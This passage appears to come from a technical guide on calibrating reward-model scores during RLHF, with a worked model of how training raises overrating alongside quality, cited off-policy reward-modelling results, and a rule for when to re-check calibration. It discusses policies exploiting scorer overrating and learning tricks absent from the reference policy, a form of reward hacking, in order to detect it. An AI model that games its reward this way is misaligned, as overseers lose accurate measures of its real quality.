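A policy in training changes in a particular direction, towards whatever its scorer rates highly. Under the usual penalty, with strength $\beta$, ideal training multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{s/\beta}$, where $s$ is its score. Write $s=q+e$, where $q$ is quality and $e$ is overrating. If the two vary independently and normally among the reference policy's answers to a prompt, training raises their averages by

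$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\beta}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\beta}.$$

With both variances equal to 1 and $\beta=2$, the average score rises by 1.0, with 0.5 from better quality and 0.5 from more overrating. If the policy was overrated by 0.6 before training, it is overrated by 1.1 afterwards, so an offset of 0.6 is now too small.

Calibration should last longer. In this idealized case, training reweights answers only by their score, so answers with the same score keep the same expected quality. This may partly explain why the calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* held throughout a training run.

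A calibration can still lack data at the scores a new policy reaches. With $\beta=0.5$, the average score rises by 4, to a level that only about one in 400 of the reference policy's answers exceeded. A calibration fitted on 400 labelled answers would have roughly one example above that level. Real training also does more than reweight the reference policy's answers, since a policy can learn a trick that the reference policy almost never used.

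In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tried to keep the reward model up to date without new labels. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrained it on the original preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy was more likely to write. For a 1-billion-parameter policy that summarizes posts, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with standard training to 73.6%.

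Much of that gain may instead have come from moving the penalty's reference point to the current policy at each retraining. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The method also flattened the weights so heavily that a pair a million times more likely under the new policy counted at most about 1% more. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which had the largest mismatch in the CHARM study, judged these wins, but a repeat with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge gave a similar gain (57.0% to 70.4%).

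*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also adapts the reward model to the policy's latest answers during training, and reports faster learning and better results on the true reward. Neither experiment shows how long a link lasts. Ackermann and colleagues found that retraining more often gave worse results, but they suspect this was because another part of the training algorithm had to restart each time.

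### When to re-estimate

The following rule combines these results. Its numerical thresholds are judgment calls, and nobody has tested them on reward scores.

1. Re-estimate the link after any change to the scorer, its instructions or its input format, and before reporting scores for a new generator, a much larger model or a new domain. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends versioning rubrics, prompts, thresholds and normalization together with the reward model, which makes such changes easy to spot.
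2. During training, check the link when more than 5% of the policy's answers outscore 99% of the answers used to fit it. With normal scores, this happens once the average has risen by about 0.7 standard deviations.
3. Check it too if the policy's score rises on the reward model that trains it but not on a second, independently trained one.
4. At each check, have people grade a random sample of the policy's current answers. Keep the link only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its average error lies within the difference that matters.
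5. Compare the errors on low-scoring and high-scoring answers. If they differ, refit the slope as well as the offset.

The fourth step takes many grades. If errors on individual answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the tolerance is 0.2, an unbiased link needs about 260 grades to have an 80% chance of passing. With a tolerance of 0.1, it needs about 1,050. An evaluator who can't collect that many should report that the link is unverified for the current policy, and use that policy's scores only to compare answers to the same prompt.
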